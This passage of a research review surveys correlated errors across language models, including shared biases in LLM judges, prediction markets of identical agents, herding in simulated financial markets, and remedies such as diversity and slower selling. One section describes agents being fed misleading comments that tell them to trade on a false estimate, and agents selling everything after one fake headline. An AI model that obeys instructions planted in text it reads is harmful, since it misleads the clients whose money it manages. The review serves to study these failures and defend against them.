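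To test whether people had picked up the models' errors, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The combined human forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but nearly all of this shift was explained by movement towards the truth, which is expected as news comes in. The remaining shift towards the models was 2.3 percentage points for every 100 points of distance between the human and model forecasts, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.36).

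That is weak evidence that people are unaffected, because a study of this size would detect a true effect as large as the estimate only 23% of the time. Metaculus forecasters also have little reason to defer to these models, since their own combined forecasts were considerably more accurate than any of the three models' forecasts. Less experienced people may copy the models more.

Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models were most biased. On questions from before ChatGPT, the two correlated at 0.87 across five subjects, which suggests that the models learned some of these biases from human writing. On later questions the correlation was −0.28, but that is based on only 60 questions across the five subjects, so the change could easily be due to chance. If models do inherit human biases, a human reviewer is not a fully independent check on a model.

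### Measurements on the models of 2026

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs of responses, each model agreed with the reference answer 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to 1.41 independent judges, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When the researchers added three versions of Google's Gemini, errors were no less correlated between companies (0.42) than among the Geminis (0.40).

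They controlled for difficulty by estimating it from a separate group of smaller, older models, which avoids the problem of the ten copies. The average correlation among the leading models stayed at 0.47 on the first dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on a second, about safety. This is weak evidence against difficulty as the explanation, because the older models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and on the first dataset their errors barely correlated with those of the leading models (0.07). Difficulty for the older models is therefore a poor guide to difficulty for GPT-5.6. Mistakes in the reference answers could also contribute to the correlation, because judges that all answered correctly would then be marked wrong together.

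A panel that mixes old and new models is more independent because the correlation between them is low. Six leading models and five older ones were equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, compared with 1.88 for the six alone. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok by themselves were right 93.3% of the time.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* is a broader study of 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs still made more joint errors than this baseline predicted, by 9% to 17% of the maximum possible excess. The excess was smallest for pairs whose writing differed most in structure, as measured by how much a compression program could shorten their texts together.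 Differences in meaning did not predict the excess. However, the baseline uses each model's overall error rate and so does not fully account for question difficulty, which means some of the excess may come from the mixture of easy and hard questions that Jo and colleagues describe.

Small models also make similar mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 of them on rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after corrections for extreme values, and models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than other models. An audit ruled out mistakes in the answer key as the main cause, but could not separate the effect of shared training text from the effect of features of the questions.

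Better models make fewer errors, so there are fewer to compare. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on difficult science questions. One comparison had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, too few to establish whether they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an exception to the trend towards similarity among the strongest models. Claude and Gemini did best on its 62 tasks, and their deviations from the desired responses hardly correlated (0.12). In the weaker group of eight models, the average correlation was 0.90. One pair of models on 62 tasks doesn't outweigh the larger studies, but the result suggests that two strong models can have quite different weaknesses on some kinds of work.

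## 2025 and 2026: groups of agents, financial markets and diversity as a remedy

Benchmarks can show that models make the same mistakes, but not what happens when many agents act on those mistakes at once. Most research on that question concerns finance, where individually prudent institutions can hold the same positions and sell them at the same time.

The crash of October 1987 is the classic case. At the time, according to Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, institutions managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, a formula that limited losses by selling shares as prices fell. For one fund, this is a sensible precaution. When many funds follow the formula, their sales push prices down, and the formula then calls for more sales. Suppose each fall in prices triggers enough selling to cause a further fall κ times as large. Adding up the rounds gives

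total fall = initial fall / (1 − κ).

An initial fall of 4% ends at 8% if κ is 0.5 and at 20% if κ is 0.8. In this simple version, κ grows in proportion to the share of the market that follows the formula, so a rule that is harmless when one fund uses it can become dangerous when a hundred do.

The analogy with AI agents is imperfect because the funds of 1987 shared an explicit selling rule, which anyone could have studied in advance, while agents built on the same foundation model would share unwritten ways of interpreting the news.

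### What central banks have warned about

The Bank of England warned in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* that a common weakness in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It said AI trading strategies could also lead firms to take similar positions and react alike under stress, even if each firm manages its own risks well. But autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widely deployed, according to the Bank.

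The European Central Bank raised the possibility of herding in an article by Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024), *The rise of artificial intelligence*. Its latest analysis is Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*, published in November. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the analysis found that relying on a few AI providers could expose institutions to shared risks even when they use the technology for different tasks. However, the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) ranked uniform models as a lesser concern than the difficulty of monitoring AI and the concentration of providers.

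These are warnings about what could happen. Agents have since begun to trade for the public. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for them by September 2026. But Kohli notes that large-scale data on such trading do not yet exist, so the evidence on how groups of agents affect markets comes mostly from simulations.

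### A prediction market of identical agents

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group of agents forecasts better than one. In a prediction market, traders buy shares in possible answers, and the price of an answer serves as the group's estimate of its probability. Ten agents, all running Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B, started with $100 each and traded on 50 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. An agent could see the current price of an answer and bought shares if its own confidence in that answer was higher.

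The agents' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, which made the ten agents equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 agents did no better. Copies of Llama that answered separately, without seeing the same prices, still had a correlation of 0.59, so most of the similarity arises without contact between agents.

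Begin and colleagues traced part of it to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer evaluators preferred. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an openly documented model, before and after this step. The correlation between runs of the same version rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Each comparison was between runs of one model, so the results show that preference training makes a model more consistent with itself, not that it makes models from different companies more alike. A higher correlation does not always mean more joint failures. Preference training also raised the larger model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, and by the formula for two agents, the chance of two copies both failing dropped from about 20% to 18%. The small model's accuracy improved much less, and its chance of joint failure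 rose from about 25% to 29%.

The questions may also exaggerate the problem. They come from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions that models are likely to have absorbed from the same sources. Each question has only two options, so agents that err must choose the same wrong answer.

### When traders read the same news

In a market, it can be useful for agents to act alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumps from $100 to $120 and later drops to $90. Some traders buy and sell at random. The others are language models, which are given the price and an imperfect estimate of the true value. As language models replaced more of the random traders, prices followed the true value more closely. This happened with all three models tested, two versions of Claude and one of Gemini.

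The researchers then gave every agent the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only language models, the average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times the baseline. Every trade by a language model pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but only 42% to 68% of trades did when the comments were misleading, depending on the model.

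The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily models follow instructions in text they read. Each market contained only one language model, so the experiment did not test whether a mix of models would have resisted better. But all three models were misled, which suggests mixing them would have offered limited protection.

Wang and Saxena found a similar weakness in models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. All three sold their entire holding after reading one fake headline. They also sold everything in a test based on the false press release that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved like these models, one fake headline caused a crash in every run.

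### Mixed markets can be less stable

Mixing models can also create instability. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) put six agents in a market where the price depends on their average forecast, so if most agents expect a rise, their forecasts help cause it. The asset's true value was 60, and the researchers counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

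At first, all six agents ran on the same model. Of the six models that were later combined, two produced a bubble every time and four never did. When each agent ran on a different one of these models, about half of the 50 runs produced a bubble. That is more than the one-third average for the six single-model markets, and much worse than a market that used only one of the four models that never produced a bubble.

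The steady models behaved differently when they traded with the others. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 when it traded with copies of itself. Among five agents that followed price trends, it began to predict their behaviour and follow the trend too. It earned more than they did and made the price swings sharper. GPT-5 Mini also started to follow the trend, but more cautiously, and dampened the swings.

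These bubbles arise because agents react to one another through the price, so making their initial errors independent would not necessarily prevent them. The result is evidence that diversity can fail to stabilise a market. It is a poor guide to how often this would happen, because the market is very simple, with six forecasters and no one who can profit by betting against a bubble.

### Shared opinions and synchronised selling

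Kohli's model of wealth management separates two things that agents might have in common, opinions about investments and automatic rules for selling. Each simulated client has an agent that forms a view of 20 shares, adjusts the client's portfolio and checks its risk every day. Part of the view is common to all AI providers, part is specific to one provider, and part reflects the client's circumstances. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile. About 30% have a rule that halves holdings after a loss of 15%. The agents trade immediately, and their trades move prices. The background price movements come from real US share returns between 1990 and 2022.

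Kohli measured extreme selling by the fall that agents cause in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When agents managed 5% of the market, this fall was about 1.4%. It grew as agents managed more money, but not as more of them used the same provider. An agent usually sells one stock to buy another, so shared opinions cause crowding into the same stocks more than selling across the whole market. The automatic rules, by contrast, make many agents reduce their holdings of every stock at the same time.

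In replays of past crises, agents managing 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 market drop by about 8.6 percentage points. They would not have deepened the slower decline of 2008, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

Sharing a provider matters much more if that provider fails. Kohli simulated a five-day error that made agents too pessimistic. The market fell by 1.05% when the error affected a provider with 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. An error common to all providers caused a fall of about 1.2%, regardless of the number of providers.

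The agents in this simulation follow fixed equations and are not language models. The finding that shared opinions rarely cause a general sell-off therefore depends on the assumption that opinions are mostly about how one share compares with another. If a popular language model produced pessimistic opinions about the whole market, the result would look more like the simulated provider failure.

### How well the remedies work

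The table gives the effects that Begin and colleagues measured in prediction tasks and Kohli measured in the wealth-management model.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Different model families | Error correlation 0.40 between families, 0.68 within them | Requires additional models |
| Different roles for copies of one model | Error correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.44 | No measurable loss of accuracy |
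| Different levels of randomness | Error correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.45 | Accuracy 4 points lower, within the margin of error |
| Ten equal AI providers | No measurable change in extreme selling | None measurable |
| Varied risk rules | Extreme selling falls by 52% | None measurable |
| Sales spread over five days | Extreme selling falls by 24% | Clients gain about 0.4% a year |
| Cap on agents' trading in a rush | Extreme selling falls by 35% | Cap applies on 15% of days |
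| Varied rules, slower sales and cap together | Extreme selling falls by 63% | None measurable; cap applies on 0.7% of days |

The figure for different model families is an average over pairs drawn from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM. Begin and colleagues convert it into 2.2 effective forecasters for a group of ten, but this assumes all ten agents come from different families. With five copies of Llama and five of Qwen, nearly half of the pairs share a model. The average correlation is then about 0.49, which gives about 1.9 effective forecasters, compared with 1.6 for ten copies of Llama. They give no accuracy figure for a mixed market, so it is unclear how much better its forecasts would be.

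Giving agents roles such as sceptic or domain expert did almost as well and required only different instructions, but roles cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. The group's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, a gain within the margin of error.

In the wealth-management model, provider diversity did little even to reduce crowding, the purpose for which Kohli recommends it. Crowding fell by only 5% when agents acted strongly on their opinions, and by 1%, too little to distinguish from zero, when they acted more cautiously. Tailoring advice more closely to each client reduced crowding by 10% to 15%, though it slightly increased extreme selling. One reason provider diversity had so little effect is that Kohli assumes about half of the variation in models' opinions is common to all providers. That assumption comes from a test of seven language models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier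 Systems*, where sharing a provider did not predict how similarly two models traded. However, only a few of the 21 pairs in that test shared a provider, and Kim and colleagues found a modest effect of provider in their much larger sample.

The most effective remedies for synchronised selling vary the agents' risk rules or slow their selling, without changing the models. Varying the rules worked best where agents sold in response to volatility, since they all see the same volatility at the same time. Slower selling worked best where they sold in response to losses, because it reduced the further losses that trigger more selling. Together, the two remedies produced a reduction of between 59% and 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried.

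Wang and Saxena also found that controls outside the model, automatic halts and hard limits on losses, prevented the crashes in their simulated market. The trading pause that US exchanges already use never started in the runs with a fake headline. The design of loss limits matters, because rules for selling after a loss cause some of the trouble in Kohli's model.

Changing how developers train models is a more fundamental remedy. Cohen and colleagues calculate how much data this would require. Suppose a model trained on one random dataset has a 10% chance of getting a particular case wrong. The chance that three models trained on separate datasets of that size all get it wrong is only 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction requires another dataset. They prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid this kind of growth in data, even by reusing data.

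A developer who cannot collect more data can split the existing dataset and train one model on each half. Each model is likely to be weaker than one trained on all the data, but the two may fail together less often than two copies of that model would. The theory covers only classification into two categories. Language model developers already draw on much of the same public text, so separate datasets that are large enough would be hard to find.

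### Who would pay for diversity, and who would monitor it

As with the firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, each operator's best choice may leave everyone worse off. An operator that adds a weaker model for diversity loses accuracy, while much of the benefit goes to others. Giving agents different roles avoids this problem because it requires almost no sacrifice from the operator.

Clients gained from slower selling in Kohli's simulations, but there all the agents slowed down together. A platform that waits while its rivals sell immediately may get a worse price, so it has a reason to sell first. A rule that applied to every platform would remove the advantage of selling first. Kohli proposes that supervisors treat the settings of client-protection rules as a matter of financial stability as well as client suitability.

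Existing regulation deals mainly with outages and other disruptions. Raconteur describes the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets requirements for managing risks from technology suppliers, and a British regime that gives regulators direct oversight of critical outside providers. Neither obviously covers a model that stays online but leads many firms to make the same bad decision.

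The Bank of England planned in 2025 to monitor AI through surveys, market intelligence and a consortium of firms. In April 2026 it told lawmakers that it was also running simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

In Kohli's simulated economies, an index based on agents' total net trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in later extreme selling. The concentration of providers explained none of it, which suggests that counting providers would be a poor way to predict a sell-off. Platforms could calculate the necessary totals without revealing individual clients' trades by combining encrypted sums and adding a little random noise. But Kohli developed and tested the index in the same simulator, so it still needs a trial on real trades.

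Kohli did not simulate gradual model updates, which Hammond and colleagues also proposed, but the provider failures suggest how much they could help. The damage was more than five times as large when an error reached 80% of agents as when it reached 10%. Releasing an update to a tenth of users first would probably limit the damage similarly, if someone noticed the fault before the rest received it. A fault that appears only during a crisis could go unnoticed if the gradual release took place in calm months.
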